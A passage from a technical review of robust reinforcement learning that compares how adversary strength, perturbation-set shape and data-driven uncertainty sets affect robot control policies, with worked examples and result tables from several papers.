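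Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, tested a small and a large adversary budget on simulated robots. They used the noisy action adversary of Tessler and colleagues, which contributes a share $\alpha$ of the action the robot performs. With $\alpha=0.01$, the policies matched the return of ordinarily trained policies in the undisturbed simulator. With $\alpha=0.2$, Hopper and HalfCheetah had much lower returns there, but most robots lost less return when their masses changed. This advantage may be partly an artefact, because the researchers measured each policy's loss from its own return at the standard mass, and a policy that starts lower has less to lose. Between 0 and 0.2, the undisturbed return generally fell as $\alpha$ rose, but not steadily, so a designer cannot find the best value from a simple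 trend.

Domain randomization involves a similar trade-off. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Yonghyeon Lee (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may act conservatively even on the nominal robot. Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only around what remains uncertain. This practical advice isn't backed by an experiment, but it explains why a better nominal model can allow a smaller budget.

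### Why a strong adversary can destabilise training

Pinto and colleagues warned of instability at very large forces. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, attribute it to the adversary having the easier task. Knocking over an inverted pendulum is easier than balancing it, so the adversary learns faster than the protagonist. The protagonist then gathers most of its experience while falling and learns little about staying up.

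RARL policies were trained with the adversary's maximum force set at values from 1.3 to 5.8, then tested on robots with changed masses. On the single and double inverted pendulums, performance collapsed once the force limit passed a certain point. The limit had little effect on HalfCheetah, which is much harder to knock over. Hopper's results rose and fell erratically, possibly because a forward push trips it more easily than a backward one, so a higher limit doesn't always produce a more harmful adversary.

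Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, traced how RARL's training breaks down on linear systems, even when both players have exact gradients. One of their examples has a single number $x$ as its state:

$$x_{t+1}=2.7x_t-0.45u_t-0.15w_t$$

The protagonist picks $u$ to minimise the total of $x^2+u^2-2.07w^2$, and the adversary picks $w$ to maximise it. As in H-infinity control, a penalty on the disturbance takes the place of a budget, so a lower penalty means a stronger adversary.

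Without control, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The policy $u=4.6x$ multiplies it by 0.63 instead, so the system settles down if undisturbed. But a steady push of size $w$ holds the state at about $0.41w$, which adds $3.64w^2$ per step to the protagonist's cost and only $2.07w^2$ to the adversary's. The adversary can therefore always gain by pushing harder, so it has no best response. When Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary against this policy, its updates led straight to the region where the state grows without limit. At the game's equilibrium, where the policy is about $u=5.5x$, a steady push adds only $1.17w^2$ per step to the protagonist's cost, so the adversary does not gain by pushing harder.

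Starting from a safe policy does not guarantee stability if each player's turn is too long. Zhang and colleagues started another run from $u=6.6x$, which withstands every push at this penalty, and the adversary learned its best response, about $w=2.56x$. They then froze the adversary and trained the protagonist, which also destabilised the system. The adversary's penalty counts as the protagonist's gain, and the frozen adversary pushes in proportion to the state. The protagonist can therefore gain by controlling the system badly, because a larger state increases the adversary's penalty.

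They fix this by letting the adversary reach its best response before each small update of the protagonist. They prove that this converges to the equilibrium and keeps the system stable throughout, if the first policy already withstands every disturbance at the chosen penalty. To find such a policy, they start from an ordinary stable one and reduce its H-infinity ratio of error to disturbance until it meets this condition. In the example, raising the penalty above 3.64 would also have made $u=4.6x$ a safe starting policy, but it would have weakened the adversary.

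RARL limits the adversary's force directly and its robots are nonlinear, so the example does not predict when a robot's training will fail. Direct limits and penalties are closely related, though. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) caps the average squared disturbance at $\varepsilon$, and its solution starts from a version that penalizes the disturbance instead. The problem reduces to ordinary linear-quadratic control when there is no adversarial disturbance, and to H-infinity control when there are worst-case disturbances but no random noise. The designer still has to choose the size of the cap or penalty.

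### Limiting the effect of each push

Zhai and colleagues kept RARL's forces but penalised both players when a disturbance had too much effect for its size. Their constraint comes from the theory of dissipative systems. It uses a function $F(s)$ that measures how unsettled the system is, much as energy measures the swing of a pendulum. On average over the states visited, $F$ has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\ \le\ \tfrac12\left(\beta^2\lVert w\rVert-\lVert r\rVert\right)$$

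where $w$ is the disturbance, $r$ is the output to be limited and $\beta$ is the maximum ratio from H-infinity control. A disturbance may raise $F$, but only by an amount that depends on its size. When one adds up the inequality over a whole run, all the values of $F$ cancel except the first and the last. Since $F$ is never negative, the total output is at most $\beta^2$ times the total disturbance, plus twice the starting value of $F$.

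Training subtracts a multiple of the difference between the constraint's left and right sides from each player's objective. This gives the protagonist an added incentive to keep the system stable. Because a larger force relaxes the constraint, the adversary is penalized only when its push unsettles the system by more than a push of that size allows, for instance by tipping a pole that is close to falling.

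Zhai and colleagues then tested the policies on 100 combinations of two body masses, each between 0.1 and 1.9 times the standard value. The table gives the number of combinations in which a policy failed less than 2 per cent of the time.

| Training | Single pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| Noisy action adversary | 71.2 | 26.9 | 46.8 | 12.9 |
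| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Domain randomization on the test masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The constraint nearly doubled RARL's score on Hopper and improved it by smaller amounts elsewhere. Policies trained with the constraint also tolerated higher force limits on the two pendulums. Another, trained in simulation, flew a real quadrotor through racing gates with up to 99 grams of extra load. The researchers did not fly a RARL policy for comparison, so the flight is weak evidence for the constraint.

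The theory does not guarantee these results. It requires $F$ to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but the program fits $F$ to an estimate, often negative, of how much better each action is than the policy's average. The inequality also limits the reward, which a walking robot should maximize, whereas H-infinity control limits an error. It is therefore safer to treat the constraint as a useful penalty than as proof of stability. The designer must also choose $\beta$, the maximum force and the body parts that the adversary can push.

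*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) defines dissipativity on bounded sets so that a program can verify the condition for a trained neural network. The system must also stay within the permitted states from any permitted starting state and under any permitted disturbance. The designer must specify the set of disturbances and the class of modelling errors before the check.

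### Adjusting the adversary's share during training

Liu and colleagues proposed changing $\alpha$ as training proceeds, so that nobody has to find the best fixed value for each robot. At each update, their program calculates the squared distance $d$ between the protagonist's action and the adversary's. It compares this with a running average $\bar d$ and changes the share by

$$\alpha_j=\alpha_{j-1}+\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}(\bar d_{j-1}-d)\,\sigma\!\left(|\bar d_{j-1}-d|\right)$$

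$$\bar d_j=\rho\,\bar d_{j-1}+(1-\rho)\,d$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size, $\sigma$ is a scaling function and $\rho$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the two actions are closer than usual, the adversary's share rises, and if they are further apart, it falls. The mixture moves the protagonist's action by $\alpha$ times the difference between the two, so the rule tends to even out the size of the disturbance. (One passage in the paper describes the reverse, with a weaker attack when the actions are close.)

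In simulation, the adaptive policies achieved almost as high a return as ordinary ones during training, while a fixed share reduced the return. Liu and colleagues then tested four robots, each on 121 combinations of mass and friction. The adaptive policies did best overall, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. On those two robots, they also beat policies trained with a randomly varying share, which suggests that the rule for setting the share matters, not just the variety.

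Another of their experiments is less favourable to the adaptive rule. They varied $\rho$ on Hopper and attacked the finished policies by falsifying their observations. The best setting, $\rho=0.5$, gave a return of 2,621 under attack, and $\rho=1$ gave 2,566, a small difference compared with standard deviations of about 800. But with $\rho=1$ the running average stays at its initial value of zero, so the formula can only lower the adversary's share, and the adversary should eventually disappear. If the program follows the formula, a policy whose adversary disappeared during training was about as robust to this attack as one trained with the adaptive rule.

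The rule also cannot measure how strong real disturbances are, because it only compares the actions of two networks in a simulator. Liu and colleagues chose an initial share of 0.1 by searching on Hopper and reused it for the other robots. Their adversary also alters only motor commands, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

### Making the adversary pay for its force

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) train the adversary to maximise the ratio $J_1/J_2$, rather than $J_1$ alone as in RARL. Here $J_1$ is the expected discounted sum of the protagonist's costs, and $J_2$ is the expected discounted sum of the squared disturbances. They call the method cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training, or CoDRA.

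To see when a stronger push pays, take the logarithm of the ratio, which has its maximum in the same place:

$$\ln\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\ln J_1-\ln J_2$$

If $\phi$ is a parameter of the adversary's network, the slope of this objective is

$$\frac{1}{J_1}\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial\phi}-\frac{1}{J_2}\frac{\partial J_2}{\partial\phi}$$

The first term is the relative growth of the cost and the second is the relative growth of the squared disturbance. The adversary gains from a change only if the first is larger. For example, doubling every push in a fixed sequence quadruples $J_2$, so it raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. If the cost rises from 2 to 6 while $J_2$ rises from 1 to 4, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. RARL's adversary would still choose the stronger pushes.

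For a fixed adversary, the protagonist's update points in the same direction as in ordinary adversarial training. The ratio therefore affects the protagonist only by changing the disturbances it meets. The ratio resembles the one in H-infinity control, but Lee and Lee point out that they evaluate it for one learned adversary rather than the worst possible disturbance, so it gives no formal guarantee.

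They tested CoDRA on a cart with a single pole and on a cart with two linked poles. During training, the adversary could push the single pole sideways with a force of up to 2.5, or the upper of the two linked poles with up to 5. In the tests, a constant sideways force replaced the adversary. These are the average costs on the double pendulum over 20 training runs:

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
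|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8 per cent of trials, while those of the five main competitors fell in 54 to 100 per cent. At a force of 6, which is beyond the training limit, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 78 per cent. CoDRA still had the lowest average cost, but its lead over RARL was barely larger than chance variation would explain.

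Lee and Lee also halved and doubled the masses of the two links. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations, but its average cost over all nine was statistically indistinguishable from the average for training with random pushes. In the ninth combination, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the probabilistic action adversary of Tessler and colleagues.

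The results on the single pendulum were weaker:

| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst mass combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Probabilistic action adversary | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Noisy action adversary | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

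Under a force of 6, more than twice the training limit, RARL and ordinary training both had lower average costs than CoDRA. The costs varied so much between runs that few of the differences are reliable.

Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would be most destabilising, but leave the explanation to future research. The ratio may explain this. In a linear system, the cost is roughly a fixed amount plus a multiple of the squared force. Making the push 1 per cent stronger therefore raises the squared force by about 2 per cent but the cost by less, so the adversary gains by pushing more gently and the protagonist gets little practice. On the double pendulum, a slightly stronger push can cause a fall, which ends the trial with a penalty of 10, and this jump in cost can make a strong push worthwhile. The program adds 1 to the denominators in the update, which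 weakens the incentive to push gently but may not remove it.

The original RARL experiments also lacked a comparison with random pushes. On the double pendulum, training with random pushes at the same point led to lower costs than RARL at forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass combinations. The comparison is not exact, because the random pushes had no upper limit and about a tenth of them would have exceeded the learned adversary's maximum of 5. Still, it suggests that training with an unrestrained learned adversary can be worse than training without a learned adversary.

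CoDRA removes the need to choose a penalty, but the force limits must still be chosen, and Lee and Lee set them separately for each pendulum. They also chose which body the adversary pushes and in which direction.

### Which disturbances could the data have missed?

None of these remedies uses a measurement of how large real disturbances are. In their book *Robustness* (2008), the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent describe a way to do this for models of an economy. They argue that a decision-maker has little reason to prepare for a disturbance that would have been obvious in the data already collected. The budget should therefore cover disturbances that could plausibly have gone unnoticed in the data.

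In their procedure, an economist chooses a penalty on the disturbance, solves for the worst case and simulates many data sets, each as long as the real one. Half come from the nominal model and half from the disturbed model. For each data set, the economist picks the model under which the data are more likely. The detection-error probability is the share of wrong picks, which is 50 per cent if the models are indistinguishable and close to zero if they can almost always be told apart. The economist then adjusts the penalty until this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10 or 20 per cent.

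For a robot, suppose an engineer has measured the force on a cart at 100 steps. In the nominal model, this force is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 newtons, independently at each step. The disturbed model adds a steady headwind of $w$ newtons. Choosing the likelier model then amounts to checking whether the average measured force is closer to zero or to $w$. For $n$ measurements with standard deviation $s$, the probability of a wrong choice is

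$$p=\Phi\left(-\frac{w\sqrt n}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A headwind of 1 newton gives $p=31$ per cent, and one of 5 newtons gives 0.6 per cent. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the budget is about 2.6 newtons. With 10,000 measurements, it shrinks to 0.26 newtons, because a longer record can rule out weaker winds.

The engineer still has to choose the threshold, but an error rate is easier to interpret than a mixing share or a penalty. The calculation also assumes that the headwind was blowing while the engineer collected the data. If the cart later carries a new load or drives onto ice, the engineer can't use the old data to tell how large the change might be. A budget based on detection ignores damage too, and a 2-newton wind might be harmless to one cart and tip over another.

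The method also depends on the noise in the nominal model. In a simulator without noise, a single exact measurement would reveal any headwind, so the budget would be zero. The engineer can also test only for disturbances that affect the measurements. If the sensors record only forces along the motor's axis, a sideways wind of any strength would go undetected, and the data would set no limit on it.

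## What shape should the set have across states, dimensions and time?

Two perturbation sets with the same budget can allow different combinations of disturbances. A set may allow a floor that is slippery at one spot and sticky at the next, or it may require the same friction everywhere. It may let the wind reverse at every step or only turn slowly. If the set's shape is unrealistic, the policy has to guard against combinations that never occur.

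### Independent choices at each state

Most of the theory of robust MDPs relies on rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose in one situation without regard to its choices in others. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, distinguish two versions. In an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, each state and action has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of permitted transition probabilities, and the adversary may combine its picks freely:

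$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

An $s$-rectangular set has one such component for each state, so the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. This matters when the action should have no influence on the disturbance. For example, a shop's customers do not know how much stock the manager has ordered, but an $(s,a)$-rectangular adversary could still choose low demand after every large order and high demand after every small one. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly objects that, in models from operations research, an adversary with this much freedom can violate natural constraints of the system.

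A drawback of $s$-rectangular sets is that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, whereas an $(s,a)$-rectangular set always has a deterministic best policy.

Rectangularity makes dynamic programming possible. Robust value iteration finds the worst transition probabilities for one state at a time. In a rectangular set, these separate choices always combine into a permitted model, so the result is the true worst case. In other sets, they may combine into a model that the set excludes, so the algorithm has to search over complete models instead. This is why the problem can be NP-hard for general sets.

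### One parameter, two states

Suppose a delivery robot has to push a crate out of its way and then climb a ramp. The friction $f$ is unknown but the same in both places, and lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Higher friction makes the crate harder to push, so the robot moves it with probability $1-f$. It also gives the wheels more grip on the ramp, so the robot climbs with probability $f$. The robot gets one attempt at each task and earns 1 if both succeed.

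The expected reward is $f(1-f)$, which is lowest at either end of the range, where it is 0.16. A rectangular set also lets the adversary choose 0.8 at the crate and 0.2 at the ramp, which lowers the expected reward to $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, a value that no single $f$ could produce. This is still a valid guarantee, because the rectangular set contains every real floor, but it can lead to a worse decision. If the robot could instead call for help for a guaranteed reward of 0.1, it would call under the rectangular set but try the crate under the one-parameter set.

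The extra freedom does not lower the worst-case return when the same parameter value is worst in every state. If roughness also hindered the robot on the ramp, the adversary would choose 0.8 in both places even if it could choose separately. Goyal and Grand-Clement give a two-state example in which both states have the same unknown transition distribution. The smallest rectangular set containing all the possible pairs of distributions also lets the two differ, but the same distribution is worst for both states, so the worst-case return does not change.

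To link states without losing efficient computation, Goyal and Grand-Clement build every transition distribution from a few shared factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_i u^i_{sa}\,w_i(s')$$

The weights $u$ are fixed, and the adversary picks each factor $w_i$, itself a distribution over next states, independently of the other factors, so one pick can affect many states at once. An efficient algorithm provably finds the best policy, which can be deterministic. In two numerical examples, policies for this set had higher returns under the nominal model than policies for $s$-rectangular sets. But the factor model cannot represent the crate and the ramp. The crate leads to the ramp or to failure, and the ramp leads to the goal or to failure, so the two states cannot share a factor that varies.

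### Winds that reverse and winds that persist

Even if the set is not rectangular, an adversary that can change the friction at every step can defeat the delivery robot by making the floor rough for the crate and smooth again before the robot reaches the ramp. Limiting how fast a disturbance can change is therefore another way to exclude implausible combinations.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, object that the usual budget lets a strong wind blow south-east at one step and north-west at the next. They add a second limit. If $p_t$ is the disturbance to the observation or action at step $t$, the adversary has to satisfy

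$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$, the limit on how much the disturbance can change per step, to a fifth of $\epsilon$, the limit on its size. Reversing a full-strength disturbance then takes ten steps. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least $2\epsilon$, the limit on change has no effect.

Their training method, GRAD, is a version of policy-space response oracles. In each round, it adds a protagonist trained against an equilibrium mixture of the existing adversaries, and an adversary trained against a mixture of the existing protagonists. It stops when neither side can gain much by adding a policy.

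Liang and colleagues prove that this approaches an equilibrium for tasks with a fixed length and finitely many actions. Their five simulated robots have continuous actions, so the proof does not cover them.

They tested each finished policy by training new adversaries against it. When coupled adversaries falsified the observations, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. When adversaries disturbed the humanoid's actions, GRAD was ahead by 17 per cent against ordinary adversaries and 40 per cent against coupled ones. But GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, while the baselines with alternating training had 2 or 10 million. One baseline also trained against a coupled adversary, so GRAD's advantage over that baseline must come from the populations or the longer training.

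Loosening the second limit can only make the true worst case worse, because every coupled disturbance is still permitted without it. Yet in the tests, a robust policy trained with an earlier method, WocaR-PPO, did better as Liang and colleagues loosened the limit, which could not happen if the adversary's search were perfect. They explain that a tighter limit narrows the search, and that a steady push in one direction disrupts a robot more than alternating pushes. The limit therefore helped the adversary find damaging disturbances that the larger set already contained.

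### Masses and lengths that change slowly

*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets the vector of physical parameters $\psi$ move by at most $L$ per step. Its example is a pendulum of unknown mass and length. Without the limit, the adversary could make the pendulum short and heavy at one step and long and light at the next. The limit keeps changes gradual, as they might be if the rod wore down or stretched.

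The adversary's options now depend on its previous choice, which breaks ordinary robust value iteration. Zouitine and colleagues repair it by treating $\psi$ as part of the state. The adversary then chooses only the change $b$, and the limit on $b$ is the same at every step:

$$v(s,\psi)\leftarrow\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lVert b\rVert\le L}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s',\psi+b)\right]$$

They prove that these updates converge without the usual rectangularity assumption. The solution is a policy that observes $\psi$, which a real robot seldom can, so they trained three versions. One observes the parameters, one observes the previous state and action, from which it may infer the parameters, and one observes only the current state.

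For the versions that do not observe $\psi$, they prove only that the worst-case return changes gradually. If the rewards stay fixed and the transition probabilities change by at most $L_P$ per step in L1 distance, the return changes by at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)^2$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $L_P=0.001$, this bound is 9.9 per step. The maximum return is 100, so the bound is uninformative after about ten steps.

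The experiments used five simulated robots with three uncertain parameters each. Zouitine and colleagues scaled the results so that ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3, an earlier method that trains against the worst physical parameters, scores 1. These are averages over the robots, and the time-constrained rows are versions of M2TD3:

| Training | Worst slow drift | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
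|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, observes parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Time-constrained, observes current state | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Time-constrained, observes previous step | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Time-constrained, observes parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The two policies that observe the parameters give the clearest comparison. Limiting the speed of change in training raised the score under slow drift from 1.39 to 3.07, but lowered the score at the worst fixed parameters from 1.31 to 0.39. That drop is no larger than the reported spread, so it is uncertain. The version that observes only the current state matched M2TD3 at the worst fixed parameters on average, but on Ant it did no better than ordinary training.

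The parameters drifted very slowly in these tests, by at most a thousandth of one parameter's range per step. The drift scores are also close to the averages over fixed parameters, which suggests that the tests mostly measured average performance. This may be why domain randomization did so well. A time-constrained version of RARL scored 1.46, no better than domain randomization.

A limit on how fast disturbances can change also wrongly rules out sudden changes, such as when a robot steps from carpet onto ice or picks up a heavy box. A designer who expects such events has to allow occasional jumps as well as slow drift.

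### Different limits for different sensors

Adversaries that falsify observations usually have the same limit for every sensor reading. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show how uneven the effect can be. They took a trained Hopper policy with an average total reward of 3,548 and added a constant error to one reading at a time:

| Reading | Error of 0.2 | Error of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
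| Height | 2,169 | 1,094 |
| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,584 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 415 |

An error of 0.2 in the height reduced the policy's reward by more than a third, while the same error in the torso angle made no real difference. The ranking of the dimensions depends on the size of the error, since at 0.4 the angular velocity mattered most. The robot's state matters too, because a robot about to fall can tolerate less error.

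Chen and colleagues therefore give each reading $i$ its own limit $r_i(s)$ in each state. They look for the largest limits that keep the loss of discounted return within a chosen tolerance $\beta$:

$$\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i(s)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\nu}\left[J(\pi)-J(\pi_\nu)\right]\le\beta$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's ordinary return, $J(\pi_\nu)$ is its return when the adversary $\nu$ falsifies its observations within the limits, and the expectation is over states that the undisturbed policy visits. An exact solution is impractical because the loss depends on which states the robot reaches under attack, so the method approximates the solution in four steps.

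1. They write the loss in terms of advantages, which measure how much better each action is than the policy's average in that state.
2. They use the states from undisturbed runs in place of those reached under attack. To compensate, they add a penalty, with strength $\alpha$, for attacks that greatly change the policy's action probabilities.
3. They approximate the loss from small errors by a quadratic function, with a slope $g_i$ for each reading and a matrix of curvatures.
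4. They replace that matrix with a larger diagonal one, with entries $M_i$, so that each reading contributes separately to the estimated loss.

The constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\left(\tfrac12M_i r_i^2+|g_i|\,r_i\right)\right]\le(1-\gamma)\beta$$

and, as long as no limit reaches its minimum or maximum, the solution is

$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the same for all states and readings, and it grows with the tolerance. Rearranging the solution gives $|g_i|+M_ir_i=\kappa$, so widening any limit by the same small amount would add the same estimated loss. For example, suppose two readings have zero slope and curvatures of 1 and 4 in every state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a tolerance of 40, $\kappa$ is 0.8, so the limits are 0.8 and 0.2.

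Chen and colleagues tested the method in 48 settings, combining three robots, four training algorithms and four tolerances from 5 to 40. In each setting, they ran four kinds of attack and recorded the largest loss. This loss was within the tolerance in 77 per cent of the settings and at most 1.25 times the tolerance in 85 per cent. Some failures were large, such as a loss of 128 on Walker2d at a tolerance of 40, and a stronger attack might have found more. Still, a uniform limit controls the loss much less well. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 0.05 on every reading, one policy lost 84.8 and another only 0.6.

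The tolerance is also easy to misread because discounting gives little weight to late rewards. On Hopper, one policy's largest discounted loss was 30.8, below the tolerance of 40, so the policy counts as a success. But one of the attacks cut its total reward per episode from about 3,200 to 1,200. The penalty strength $\alpha$ also needs tuning for each robot and algorithm.

Chen and colleagues used these sets only to evaluate finished policies and left open how the sets would affect training. Using them in training calls for caution because the method sets the tightest limits on the readings where errors do the most harm, so a protagonist trained within those limits would get the least practice with the errors it handles worst. The limits also describe what a policy can tolerate, not how inaccurate the sensors are. If Hopper's height sensor is often wrong by 0.2, the designer needs to include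 that error in the set, however much it lowers the return.

### Sets implied by the training objective

Some training methods imply a perturbation set without stating it. They add a regularizer to the objective, a term that favours some property of the policy, often randomness in its actions. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that regularizing the policy in this way is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case over a set of reward functions.

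For example, suppose a robot has two actions and the errors in their rewards, $e_1$ and $e_2$, satisfy $e_1^2+e_2^2\le1$. A policy that always takes the first action can lose 1, if the whole error falls on that action. A policy that chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss can lose at most about 0.71, because the worst error is then about 0.71 on each action. In general, the largest loss is $\sqrt{\pi_1^2+\pi_2^2}$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the probabilities of the two actions. Subtracting this penalty from the expected reward gives the worst case without an adversary, and the penalty favours random policies.

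This set contains only errors in the reward, so it offers no guarantee for a heavier robot or a slippery floor. Derman and colleagues cover errors in the transition probabilities by adding a second term that depends on the value function, because the harm from a wrong transition depends on the value of the next states. They prove the equivalence for $s$-rectangular sets that contain every model within a given distance of the nominal one. Their method avoids a separate minimisation at every update, but the set is still rectangular and can still include combinations like the rough floor and smooth ramp.

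Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study a popular method that adds a bonus for random actions to the reward. They prove that it can raise a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of transition functions. For this, the designer has to train on a more pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the next state, a measure of its unpredictability. The logarithm penalises very low rewards heavily, and the entropy term raises the reward in states where the outcome is already uncertain. Training on the original reward $r$ does not give this guarantee for $r$.

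The set of disturbances implied by an entropy bonus grows with the randomness of the policy. A larger bonus therefore widens the set, and Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with fairly large bonuses. The budget limits the average disturbance across states, so the adversary can change the dynamics drastically in a few states if it barely changes them in the others.

In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal and then faced a barrier that had not been there in training. The ordinary policy almost always hit the barrier, while the policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often went around it. The barrier is outside the implied set, so the theorem does not explain this success. The theorem's measure of distance becomes infinite when a movement that was possible in training becomes impossible, as happens with a solid barrier.

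With an implied set, the designer doesn't have to specify disturbances. But the regularizer determines the set's shape and a coefficient determines its size, and neither depends on the robot's surroundings. To check whether the set is relevant, the designer still has to choose a disturbance the robot may face, such as a torso 20 per cent heavier than the simulated one, and calculate whether the set contains it.

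## Can the set be estimated from data?

A designer with records of the real system can use them to choose the perturbation set. When there are few states and actions, the usual method is to count how often each action led to each next state, and include every set of transition probabilities reasonably consistent with the counts. For robots, researchers more often fit a simulator's parameters to recorded movements.

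### Counting transitions

Suppose the records contain $n$ transitions for each state and action. The observed frequencies form the centre of the set, which contains every distribution within an L1 distance $\psi$ of them. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius:

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sets for all states and actions contain the true transition probabilities, so the robust policy's guaranteed return is valid.

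With 10 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is about 0.52 for 100 samples per state and action, and 0.17 for 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 2. The factor $2^S$ appears because the calculation has to limit the error for every group of next states, and $S$ states form $2^S$ groups. With 100 states instead of 10, the radius for 1,000 samples is 0.40. To keep the radius constant, the number of samples per state and action has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of states, so the total number of samples grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

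These sets can be very conservative. Suppose one of the ten states is standing upright, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and another is lying on the floor, which gives no reward and which the robot can never leave. The robot has taken its usual action 1,000 times while upright and has never fallen. The set still allows about an 8 per cent chance of falling at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed return from always taking this action is about 11, compared with 100 if the robot never falls.

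A different shape of set helps in this case. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes sets in which each transition probability has its own exact binomial confidence interval. If the designer keeps the same data and confidence level and divides the 5 per cent error evenly among the 400 transition probabilities, the chance of falling is at most about 1 per cent per step, and the guaranteed return rises to about 51.

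### Shaping the set by the value of what happens next

Petrik and Russell argue that confidence sets are needlessly cautious because they make the guarantee hold for every policy at once, whatever value each next state has. The guarantee only has to hold for the policy the designer will use, so the set can leave out the true distribution as long as it contains one whose expected next value is no higher than the true distribution's.

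Their algorithm, RSVF, uses this idea as follows.

1. It starts with a guess at the value of each state.
2. For each state and action, it draws many possible transition distributions from a Bayesian posterior, which combines prior assumptions with the observed transitions. It computes the expected next value under each and finds a level that the true one exceeds with the required probability.
3. It finds the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every guess so far, at least one distribution at or below this level.
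4. It solves the robust MDP with these balls. If the balls are also pessimistic enough for the resulting values, it stops. Otherwise it adds those values to its list of guesses and repeats the last two steps.

If there is only one guess, the ball shrinks to a single pessimistic distribution. The algorithm may never finish, in which case it can use ordinary Bayesian confidence sets for the states and actions that still fail the test.

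Petrik and Russell first tested RSVF on a single transition to five states with values from 1 to 5. They simulated 200 data sets of each size and required 95 per cent confidence, which allows the guarantee to fail in 5 per cent of cases. It never failed with the ordinary sets, so they were too large. With RSVF it failed in about 5 per cent of cases, and the guaranteed values were closer to the true ones. They then tested RSVF on two complete MDPs, a six-state test problem called RiverSwim and a model of population control. RSVF again gave tighter guarantees than the other sets, but its guarantees never failed, so it was still more cautious than necessary.

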